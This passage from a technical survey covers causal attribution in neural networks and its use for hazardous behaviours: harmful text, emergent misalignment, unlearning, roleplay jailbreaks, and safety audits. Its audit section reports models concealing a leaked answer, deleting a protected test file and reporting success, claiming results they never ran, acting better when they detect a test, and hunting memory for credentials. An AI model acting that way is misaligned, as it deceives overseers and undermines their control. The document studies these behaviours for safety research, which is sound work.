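*The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) shows that many ways of assigning credit are weighted sums of these scores. The paper covers input features, such as the words "not" and "bad", which mean something different together, but the algebra also works for components that jointly carry everything that differs between the prompts. For such components, PIE is the component's own score, and TIE is the sum of the scores of every set that contains the component. With 144 components, a single TIE combines 2^143 scores into one number. The Shapley value uses the same scores but divides each one equally among the members of its set.

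Vaidvanathan and colleagues' multi-component theorem applies the same transform in the opposite direction, starting with all components at their target values and removing them. The transform then gives TIE for a single component and xINT for a larger set.

For a pair, the difference lies in the state of the other components. Suppose a behaviour has a score of 1 when it occurs, and depends on components A, B and C:

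| State of C when measuring the interaction between A and B | Quantity | The behaviour needs all three | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison value | *m*(A, B) | 0 | −1 |
| Target value | −xINT(A, B) | +1 | 0 |
| Average of the two | Average interaction | +½ | −½ |

Ma and colleagues base their pairwise terms on a pair's average interaction score over all combinations of the other features. Interaction indices, which extend the Shapley value from single components to groups, combine the same scores with different weights. Two papers can therefore report different interactions for the same pair and both be correct. A developer who wants to disable two components in an otherwise intact model needs xINT. The average is more useful for predicting the effects of many different combinations, but it can be zero for a pair that interacts positively in some of them and negatively in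 others.

### SAEs that include interactions

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) extends the ordinary SAE's sum of features with terms for products of two or three features. In one example, a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature together represent Starbucks, which is more than a star plus coffee. Separate terms for every pair would require far too many parameters, so all the pairs share a small number of output directions. With this sharing, the added terms increase the size of an SAE for GPT-2 small by only about 3%.

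In four language models with up to about 2 billion parameters, PolySAE reconstructed activity about as well as ordinary SAEs. Its single features were better at identifying properties of a text, such as its topic or language, and improved F1, a standard accuracy score, by about 8% on average. The strength of a learned interaction was almost unrelated to how often its two features occurred together. Koromilas and colleagues had a language model rate 70,000 interactions, and 12% clearly matched the combined meaning of their two features.

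They then tried to steer GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts, and PolySAE worked better than the ordinary SAE for 21 of them. However, they steered by adding the two features' separate directions. The test therefore suggests that PolySAE learns better single directions, but does not show that the product terms control the model's behaviour.

PolySAE models how features combine to form a layer's activity, whereas INT and xINT depend on what later layers do with that activity. Modelling the activity more accurately does not necessarily improve predictions of what later layers do with it. When Ma and colleagues compared six ordinary SAEs trained on the same layer of a small Gemma model, reconstruction error had almost no relation to how well single effects predicted joint ones. An auditor who wants to use PolySAE for this purpose should measure its additivity residual directly.

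### A staged search

A practical search combines several of these methods:

1. **Screen single components.** Measure PIE and TIE for every component, and keep those with a large absolute value of either. In a large model, use gradients to estimate the scores first, then repeat the measurement for the best candidates with real patching.
2. **Group the candidates.** Put components together if they have similar roles or strong cross-interactions, and patch each group as one unit. The 26 heads of the name-completion circuit have far too many subsets to test, but their seven functional groups have only 128. For each group, compare its joint effect with the sum of its members' effects, so that the interactions inside it stay visible.
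3. **Sample subsets.** If there are still too many, set each unit to its target or comparison value at random. The number of subsets should comfortably exceed the number of terms in the model. A pairwise model of 16 units has 137 terms. With 160 subsets for fitting, Ma and colleagues' pairwise model gave a better ranking than the additive one in only 9 of 18 cases, but with 224 it did so in all 18.
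4. **Test the predictions.** Fit an additive and a pairwise model, then compare both with subsets that were not used for fitting. Report the residual, how often each model gets the direction of the change wrong, and the largest error.
5. **Run the planned edit.** If a developer intends to disable a particular set, test that set directly, whatever the model predicts.

The last step is necessary because random sampling mostly draws subsets with about half of the units removed. Among 384 random subsets of 16 units, fewer than one on average has two or fewer units removed. Developers are most likely to consider these small removals, so they are worth adding to the sample.

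### Combinations that the search misses

The screening step can miss components even though it uses both PIE and TIE. Suppose any two of three components are enough to produce a behaviour. Adding one alone has no effect, and neither does removing one, because the other two remain. All three therefore have a PIE and a TIE of zero, yet removing any two of them stops the behaviour. A researcher could look for such cases by removing a random tenth of all the heads, including those that scored zero. This would remove at least two of the three in about 3% of runs, so a few hundred runs would probably reveal that the list is missing components. Identifying them would take more work.

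Large redundant groups are also hard to find. If any one of ten components can produce a behaviour, only removing all ten will stop it. About one random subset in 1,000 removes all ten, so a sample of 384 will probably contain no such case. The test subsets come from the same distribution and have the same gap, so a model can predict every one of them correctly and still be wrong about what happens when all ten are removed.

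Deliberately searching for failures is a stronger test, as it was for Wang and colleagues' circuit. A researcher can run a greedy search on a fitted model, changing one unit at a time in whichever way most increases the prediction error.

None of these steps makes up for missing prompts. If a behaviour appears only after a rare trigger phrase, the components that respond to the phrase may be inactive on every other prompt, and testing more subsets will not reveal them.

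## What has been found for hazardous behaviours

Most of the experiments described above concern names, years and verb forms. Researchers have also looked for the components behind harmful text, the broadly malicious behaviour that some models show after narrow training, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They have found components that influence these behaviours, sometimes strongly, but have rarely checked how much that influence depends on the rest of the network. The next section covers hidden objectives and awareness of being tested, which come up mainly in safety audits.

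### Harmful text

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, applied mediation analysis to six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They paired harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, with harmless requests that differ by only a few words, such as a tutorial on making a bomb and one on making a book. They ran the harmful prompt, gave one component its value from the harmless prompt, and scored the component as follows:

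effect = (distance between the harmful run and the harmless run) − (distance between the patched run and the harmless run)

The distance sums the absolute differences between two runs' next-token probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 2. A positive effect means the swap moved the output towards the harmless run's.

MLP blocks in late layers had positive effects in every model, with peaks of about 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.15 in the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and 0.05 or less in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models. Most attention blocks scored close to zero, although the first one had a strongly negative effect. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful text results mainly from failures in late MLP blocks. (Their list of models includes the instruction-tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters, but the results they plot are for the one with 3 billion.)

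They also divided the output of each MLP block into pieces of two neighbouring numbers, which gives 1,024 pieces in a model with 2,048 numbers per vector. No piece had a statistically significant effect. They take this as confirmation that a very sparse set of neurons controls the behaviour, but if anything, the result suggests the opposite. If a few neurons decided the output, their pieces should have had clear effects, unless other neurons could take their place. The plotted effects are around 0.0001, and 1,024 of them add up to about 0.1, so an effect of that size spread evenly over the block would look much the same.

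All of these experiments use noising, so they test whether a component is necessary for the difference between the two outputs. They do not show whether it is sufficient, and they do not separate its pure effect from the interaction. Adding denoising runs would not fully solve this, because *Y* here is a run's distance from the harmless run. That distance is 0 for the harmless run and cannot be negative, so every component would have a PIE of 0 or more, even one that makes harmful text less likely. A measure that can rise above or fall below its value for the harmless run, such as the log-odds of complying rather than refusing, would avoid this problem.

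The negative scores at the final layer are also puzzling. Ganguli and Moraffah say they tested whole layers by replacing all the hidden states (the residual stream vectors) with those from the harmless run. No other information could then get past the replaced layer, so the output should match the harmless run's exactly, and every layer should receive the same maximum score. But for the bomb and book prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layers 20, 22, 24 and 27 scored 0.11, 0.26, 0.13 and −0.08.

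Ganguli and Moraffah probably replaced only part of the residual stream, perhaps only what each layer added to it. If so, a negative score means that mixing activity from the two prompts produced an output further from the harmless one than the harmful prompt did. They attribute the negative score to a gate in the final layer that uses a signal from earlier layers to control whether the model complies. The same score could arise without a gate, either from an interaction between the final layer and the connection that bypasses it or from an unnatural mixture of activity.

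It is also unclear how much the scores reflect harm. A component that only carries the topic, such as bombs or books, would also get a positive score, because the next token depends on the topic. In the same example, the model's most likely next word was "calor" before patching and "shelter" after patching layer 22, and neither is a refusal or the start of a set of instructions. A better test is whether the conclusion helps prevent harmful answers. Steering three late layers towards harmless activity improved the model's defence by about 4%, which is weak evidence that these layers are a good place for a repair.

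Orgad, Wei and Zheng (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, report a more effective repair. They removed a sparse set of weights that support harmful answers, which substantially reduced harmful compliance and did only limited damage to other abilities. Removing weights found using one category of harm also reduced harmful answers in other categories. The models could still recognise and reason about harm, so the ability to produce harmful text seems to be partly separate from the ability to recognise it.

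This is good evidence that the set as a whole is necessary for much of the behaviour, but we cannot infer what each weight contributes from the effect of removing the whole set. The result is compatible with Ganguli and Moraffah's failure to find important single neurons.

### Persona features

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a developer trains a model on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

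Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. The team, from OpenAI, fine-tuned copies of the model on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 examples per subject. They measured misalignment with 44 prompts and an automatic grader. To find out what had changed inside the model, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features at the middle layer:

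1. They compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had increased.
2. They steered the original model by adding a multiple of each feature's direction to the activity at every token.
3. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They subtracted the same directions from the misaligned models to check that misalignment fell.

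The strongest feature, called the toxic persona, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its increase in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the models showed any misalignment on the 44 prompts, so it could be useful for monitoring.

Adding the feature's direction gives evidence that the feature is sufficient to cause misalignment, at least at the strengths the researchers chose. Subtracting the direction gives weaker evidence that the feature is necessary. A removal test would return the feature to its value in the original model, whereas a strong subtraction can push it far below that value, which could suppress misalignment that came from somewhere else. The subtraction does show that changing the feature is a possible way to repair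 the model.

All ten features passed both tests, so the tests give no more reason to call the toxic persona the single cause than any other feature. The features also produce different kinds of bad behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched that of any one feature. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report the effects of the features one at a time, and say that deeper study may be needed to understand how they interact. The features' directions also overlap more than random directions do, so steering with one feature partly activates the others.

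Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to GPT-4o, but this evidence also concerns one feature at a time.

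Much of this work has a weak measure of behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a single misalignment rate hides which behaviours have changed, and that the rate depends on the grader, the threshold and the prompts. Deception increased fairly consistently across models, while other changes varied a lot. A feature that seems to control "misalignment" may therefore control only some of the behaviours counted in the rate.

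### Whether one direction is enough

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, made a stronger claim about single directions. They computed a direction by subtracting a misaligned model's average activity during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. According to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. So the direction seemed to be sufficient for misalignment and largely necessary for it.

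In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions from models trained on different datasets and found that their similarity depends on the training data. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarities Soligo and colleagues found were mostly above 0.8.

| Model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
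|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The directions are similar when both datasets consist of advice or conversation, and much less similar when one consists of code. The third row is especially informative because its two datasets differ only in format.

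They then tested the directions on an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters that they had trained on bad medical advice. The model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model increased it to 15.28%.

The increase is hard to explain by geometry. If two directions are almost perpendicular, removing one leaves the other nearly intact, so the rate should have stayed about the same. The insecure-code direction may carry something that suppresses misalignment in the medical model, like the counterweights in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments. Alternatively, removing it may have disrupted the model more generally. Removing random directions for comparison would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, a developer who used a published misalignment direction to repair a different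 model could make it worse.

Even within one model, the behaviour depends heavily on the prompt. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight questions, which left the meaning almost unchanged. The average harmfulness of the answers still varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. The misalignment direction predicted this variation well in one model (correlation of 0.69) but not at all in another (−0.06). An attribution based on average scores may therefore explain little about why a particular answer was harmful.

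*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. In its experiments, a few good examples appeared to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this effect was largely due to differences in answer length. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. The OpenAI team had also restored GPT-4o's alignment quickly, with 120 examples of secure code. The newer result is a reason to check the length of the training answers before attributing such a recovery to a persona feature, though it doesn't refute the OpenAI result.

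### Restoring five attention heads

Directions and features show what a model represents but not which parts of the network produce those representations. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for attention heads that produce them. They fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Their experiments compare two models instead of two prompts, with the fine-tuned model replacing the target prompt and the original model replacing the comparison prompt.

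They first found a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers in each fine-tuned model. They then inserted the output of each head from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far the original model's activity moved towards that direction. For each fine-tuned model, they kept the five heads out of 368 with the largest effects. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

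For the main test, they ran the fine-tuned models and gave the five heads the outputs they have in the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, and each figure in the last column is an average over ten random sets. The answers did not become less coherent, and the number of correct answers to 30 maths questions changed by at most one.

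This is some of the best evidence that particular components are necessary for a hazardous behaviour, because it measures freely written answers and includes a suitable control. But the experiment was small, with 16 answers to each of nine prompts. In the medical model, restoring the five heads reduced misalignment by 10.6 percentage points more than restoring random heads did, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 20.2. Haseeb and Tahir do not report misalignment rates with single heads restored, so one of the five might account for most of the fall, or the heads might be largely redundant.

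They also inserted all five heads from each fine-tuned model into the original model. This moved the original model's activity along the misalignment direction 22% of the way towards that of the fine-tuned model for medical advice, 48% for financial advice and 52% for sports. We cannot find an interaction by subtracting between these denoising figures and the noising figures in the table, because the denoising figures measure activity while the table measures answers.

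The selection method could also have missed heads that raise misalignment only when other parts of the fine-tuned model are active. Such heads would rank low, as the induction heads did in the name-completion task.

The three shared heads seem to have similar functions in all three models. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced these heads' outputs in one fine-tuned model with those from another, the replacements had on average between 59% and 119% of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. But all three models started from the same weights, so the same heads may not matter in a separately trained model.

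### Preventing misalignment and removing it

A model can need a component to learn a behaviour but not to show it afterwards. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested both kinds of need in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nadaf had the model process the same answer after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and after a description of the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's activity gave a small set of directions, which Nadaf fixed before any fine-tuning.

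| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0.0% |
| Removing random directions throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% of answers are misaligned |
| Removing the directions from a model that is already misaligned | Misalignment falls by 36% |
| Adding the directions to the original model | Misaligned answers rise from 0.0% to as much as 45.4% |

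Nadaf describes the directions as necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment. The last row supports sufficiency, since adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. Whether they are necessary depends on when they are removed. Removing them from the finished model left about two thirds of the misalignment, either because other routes also produced it or because the removal was incomplete. Auditors usually examine finished models, so the relevant figure for them is the 36% reduction (confidence interval 17% to 52%), not the fall to zero.

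Along with the fall to zero, the model no longer gave the bad advice that the training examples were meant to teach. Nadaf acknowledges that he cannot tell whether he removed a structure specific to misalignment or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. If the model could not learn to give bad advice, its failure to generalise from that advice is not surprising.

Three attempts to edit the weights of finished models failed. After one of them, adding the directions restored the behaviour to its strength before the edit. The kind of intervention also matters during training. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the persona direction, instead of removing it, increased misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the optimiser compensated for the steering. A component can therefore pass a sufficiency test and still be a poor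 target for repair.

Nadaf measured one interaction, though between sources of training data rather than between components. He compared a model trained on bad examples from four subjects with a model made by adding up the weight changes from four separate fine-tunes, keeping the amount of data per subject the same. The mixed training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than the sum did. But the difference between the log-probabilities of misaligned and aligned answers was 9.2 lower with mixed training, because it also made the aligned answers more probable. So the sign of the interaction depends on which of these two reasonable measures the researcher uses.

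### Hazardous knowledge

Some hazards come from what a model knows, such as how to make a biological weapon or attack a computer system. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove such knowledge and keep the rest. If researchers can find where a model stores the knowledge, changing only that part seems the obvious way to remove it. This approach assumes that knowledge can be removed by changing the part that stores it.

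Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a similar step for ordinary facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They compared patching scores, which earlier researchers had used to locate facts in particular layers, with the success of edits to those layers. The scores were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. One likely reason is that an edit to another layer can succeed without erasing the stored fact, by adding a signal that later layers use instead. The title of *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reflects this distinction between where a fact is stored and where to edit.

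*Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) directly compares three methods for making a model unlearn hazardous knowledge. All three use gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the unwanted material, and two of them first select which parts of the model to change. The comparison uses two multiple-choice tests. WMDP has questions on biology and cybersecurity that stand in for dangerous knowledge, and MMLU covers general knowledge.

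| Method | Accuracy on hazardous questions | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 54.6% | 58.5% |
| Plain gradient ascent | 29.9% | 40.8% |
| Gradient ascent on the parameters with the largest gradients | 29.3% | 40.3% |
| Gradient ascent on selected modules | 29.6% | 41.5% |

The location of the change made very little difference. All three methods brought accuracy on the hazardous questions close to the 25% expected from guessing, and all three lowered general knowledge scores by 17 to 18 points. The researchers consider the module-based method strongly competitive, but for an auditor it matters more that none of the three is a good repair. Accurately locating the hazardous knowledge should have let them remove it with much less damage, so either the selected modules were the wrong ones or they also hold much of the model's general knowledge.

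Localisation has worked better in other tests. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that makes targeted edits to MLP blocks where a model stores knowledge about a particular entity. It outperformed earlier unlearning and editing methods on two benchmarks and retained more of the model's other knowledge. An important step is making the edits consistent across many prompts about the same entity, since separate edits for separate prompts tended to conflict. Neither benchmark covers hazardous knowledge, which may be harder to separate from harmless knowledge because understanding how to make a pathogen more dangerous also requires knowing a lot of ordinary biology.

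A model can recover knowledge that it seemed to have lost. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes that current methods for removing hazardous knowledge can be shallow or reversible. It also cites evidence that the places where a model stores facts stay largely the same after instruction tuning, so a stable location does not by itself make knowledge easy to remove. Redundant storage might explain this, but comparing whole methods by their final accuracy cannot test that explanation. To test it, researchers would have to disable the suspected locations separately and together, then check how easily the knowledge returns.

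It would help to know the right location in advance, as researchers do for compiled Tracr models. *LACUNA* (2026) introduces a testbed for measuring how precisely unlearning methods locate the knowledge they are meant to remove. A method that does well on such a test will still need a separate test of removal, because Hase and colleagues' result was about the step from locating knowledge to editing it.

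### Refusal and the missing interactions

Researchers disagree about whether the refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction or on several features that can partly replace one another.

Measuring interactions would help with disputes of this kind, but no study appears to have reported PIE and INT separately for a hazardous behaviour. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both on five tasks, and the closest of these to a hazardous behaviour is gender bias.

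INT can be calculated from *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), which reports how often a Llama model complied with harmful requests after researchers swapped the same components in both directions between 128 pairs of prompts. For one group of heads, noising reduced compliance by 55.5 percentage points, while denoising increased it by 17.2. In the terms used here, TIE is 55.5 and PIE is 17.2, so INT is 38.3 points. Noising had the larger effect in all six such comparisons, some of which covered whole attention or MLP blocks, and INT ranged from 7.9 to 38.3 points.

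The large INT for the group of heads suggests that they have most of their effect in combination with other activity that the prompt produces, but some of the INT may come from measuring compliance in percentages instead of log-odds. The swaps also changed the model's answers to harmless requests, so a large TIE does not make these heads a good place for a repair.

Haseeb and Tahir could make the same calculation for emergent misalignment with one more experiment. Restoring the five heads in the model trained on financial advice reduced misaligned answers by 38.2 points, which is the group's TIE. To find its PIE, they would have to insert the same five heads into the original model, have it answer the nine prompts, and compare its misalignment rate with that of the unaltered original. If the rate rose by 38 points, the heads would produce about the same effect in either model. If it hardly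 changed, the heads' effect would depend on something else that fine-tuning had altered, and the five alone would not fully explain the behaviour. Restoring each head separately would take another 720 answers per model and would show whether a developer needs to change all five.

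## Using internal evidence in a safety audit

Auditors rarely have time to trace a circuit before a developer releases a model. They mostly use internal evidence as a lead, to decide which conversations to read or which behaviour to test next. Sometimes they also use it to support an attribution, which is a claim that a component causes a behaviour. A lead is useful even if the component has no effect on the behaviour, as long as the auditor can use other evidence to confirm what she finds. An attribution needs the causal tests described in earlier sections.

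### What each method shows about cause

| Method | What the auditor does | What the result shows about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Detects a concept in a layer's activity with a classifier or a direction | The information is present, but the model may not use it |
| SAE features | Checks which features are active in a conversation, or have become more active during training | The same as a probe |
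| Readout in words | Has a second model describe the activity at one token | The same, but the description may contain invented details |
| Attribution graph | Estimates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output | An estimated effect on one prompt |
| Steering | Adds or subtracts a direction and runs the model again | The behaviour responds to the direction at that strength |
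| Patching in both directions | Swaps a component's values between matched prompts | PIE, TIE and INT on those prompts |

The first three methods provide evidence only for a storage claim, as described earlier. Timing can make this evidence somewhat stronger, because if a feature is active on the prompt, before the model has written anything, its activity cannot be a reaction to the model's answer.

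Attribution graphs draw links from one feature to the next, which makes them look more causal, but the links usually come from gradients or a simplified copy of the network. They also describe the network's state during one run, so, like noising, they can miss features that can replace each other. The auditor should therefore confirm an important link by patching in both directions.

### Hidden objectives and concealed actions

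In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested auditing methods by deliberately training a model to pursue a hidden objective, meaning a goal it doesn't state, and asking auditors to find it. If auditors find the goal, their methods produced good leads, but this doesn't show that the feature that led them to the goal also causes the model to pursue it.

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows whether the model has a hidden objective, but auditors can look for conversations in which its internal activity does not match what it writes. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes doing this during training. The company chose SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged any transcript in which a feature's highest activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. It used the features only as leads. An automated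 pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts, and staff read the most worrying ones.

In one transcript, an early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted this answer without disclosing the leak and widened the confidence interval to make it look less suspicious. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, but features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model leaked the answer by accident and then concealed the leak deliberately. The transcript alone establishes the concealment, because the model wrote out its reasoning about the interval, so the internal evidence mainly helps to interpret the search.

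In another case, the internal evidence is harder to check. The model deleted a test file it was not supposed to modify and reported success without mentioning the deletion. It never wrote about grading, but natural-language readouts of its internal state mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens. SAE features showed no sign of one. Anthropic trusts the readouts and suspects that its SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. That may be right, but the system prompt mentioned a reward for passing tests, and the readouts could have picked up the topic of grading from there. Anthropic did not test whether the model's apparent awareness of a grader affected its behaviour.

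Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, uses readouts in a similar way. A Claude-based investigator compared transcripts that monitoring had flagged with descriptions of the model's activity, looking for places where the two differed. In one coding session, the model wrote that a strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no tools for running code. Readouts at those words described the result as invented. The transcript alone shows that the claim was false. The readouts are evidence that it was not just a slip, which is more important for judging the model's honesty but harder to verify.

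Anthropic does not attribute any of these behaviours to a component, and this part of the card describes no interventions. The company concludes that the findings resemble those for earlier models and do not indicate significant misalignment.

The investigator is a Claude model, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, warns that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades bad behaviour only 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that another Claude model produced it. Shared blind spots could have a larger effect that this comparison would not detect, since a grader that does not notice a problem will miss it whoever it thinks wrote the transcript.

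### Suppressing the representation of a test

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an attempt to check for this. One set of 100 prompts consisted of honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to do something unethical. The model misbehaved on none of them, but on more than 80% it said that it seemed to be in a test.

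The experiment had four steps:

1. Researchers compared SAE features in an early version of the model and the final one. Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had increased most on tests of misalignment. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the increase could not come from the model's own remarks about being tested.
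2. They collected 14 directions that might represent being tested. Ten were SAE features. The other four were differences in activity between paired prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real scenario.
3. They subtracted one direction at a time from the model's activity at every token, and left out answers that had become garbled.
4. They repeated this with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the selected ones.

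| Test | Model mentions a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often, but only some of these suppressions led to misaligned actions. Steering with random features reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts without any steering.

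The random controls make it unlikely that any sufficiently strong disturbance would have had the same effect. But the random features match only the selected SAE features in length, not the four directions from paired prompts, whose lengths varied. Also, a rate of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a direction that produced one or two misaligned actions is hard to distinguish from a random one. The evidence is much better for the directions that reached 8–9%.

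It is also unclear what the suppression changed. A direction may improve the model's behaviour directly, by representing being tested, or indirectly, by leading the model to write that it is being tested, which then affects what follows. Anthropic raises both possibilities when discussing a related experiment. An auditor could separate them by giving the model the same opening text in every run, with or without a remark about a test, and suppressing the direction only after that text. A direction may also mix awareness of tests with something ethical, though Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the paired prompts nor the features seem to refer to good or bad behaviour.

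Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on awareness of being tested. It does not blame a single component and suspects that this awareness has many dimensions, but it reports the effect of suppressing only one direction at a time. If several representations can replace each other, suppressing them together could raise misaligned actions well above 9%. A useful next experiment would be to suppress the two most effective directions together and compare the result with suppressing each alone. This needs only one new condition and would measure how the two directions interact.

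The effect of a direction also depended on the rest of the model. Suppressing the same directions increased misaligned actions significantly more in an earlier version, which already misbehaved occasionally, than in the final version. Part of this difference may come from measuring rates close to zero, where a change in log-odds barely changes the rate. But Anthropic's interpretation, that later training had given the model other reasons to behave well, would also explain the difference.

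A steering effect does not show how much a direction matters in ordinary runs. To investigate this, the researchers drew ten answers to each honeypot from the earlier version and tested whether the summed activity of four SAE features predicted which answers were misaligned. Among answers that did not mention a test, the sum predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. However, a sum makes little allowance for interactions, so a feature that matters only when another is active could look weak.

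### The same question in 2026

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic first estimated how often the model represented being tested without saying so. In simulated conversations that did not mention evaluation, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of a test, mostly unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company, seven did. The difference suggests that the model can often distinguish tests from real use, but the simulated conversations also involved much higher stakes, and Anthropic notes that real high-stakes conversations might produce more false alarms. A probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the readouts, so the percentages depend heavily on the method.

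The company then took an early version of the model and suppressed three directions that represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The controls were better matched than in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment because they also came from pairs of similar sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. Suppressing the three directions increased misaligned behaviour moderately. Cooperation with human misuse changed the most. The effect on deception was small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

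Anthropic plotted results for suppressing one direction at a time, although its statement that suppressing "all three" had this effect could be read as describing a joint test. Each direction was a collection of vectors, one for every layer, so suppressing it changed many components at once. The result cannot show which layer was responsible or whether the layers interacted.

An experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 gave similar results, and Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in tests. Or it may recognise misuse partly by noticing that a request looks like a test, which it would also do in real conversations. The blogger thezvi responds in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it should not be so difficult to find out which is true. One way would be to suppress the direction during real attempts at misuse where the model shows no sign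 of test awareness. If the model still becomes more compliant, the direction does something besides help the model recognise tests.

A model's internal representations can contain information that has little effect on its behaviour. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. An auditor who reported only the first result would make the problem sound much worse than the evidence suggests.

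### When both directions of steering stop an action

Steering can also give results that do not fit any single score. In one coding session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to complete a task and searched the computer's memory for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Anthropic resampled this part of the session while steering with the feature:

| Change to the feature | Credential search | What the model does instead |
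|---|---|---|
| Subtract it | Less frequent | Works on the task by ordinary means |
| Add a moderate amount | Less frequent | Calls the task unsafe and refuses |

A researcher who only subtracted the feature would conclude that it promotes the search, while one who only added it would conclude that it prevents the search. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of the feature increased the bad behaviour, but adding more reduced it.

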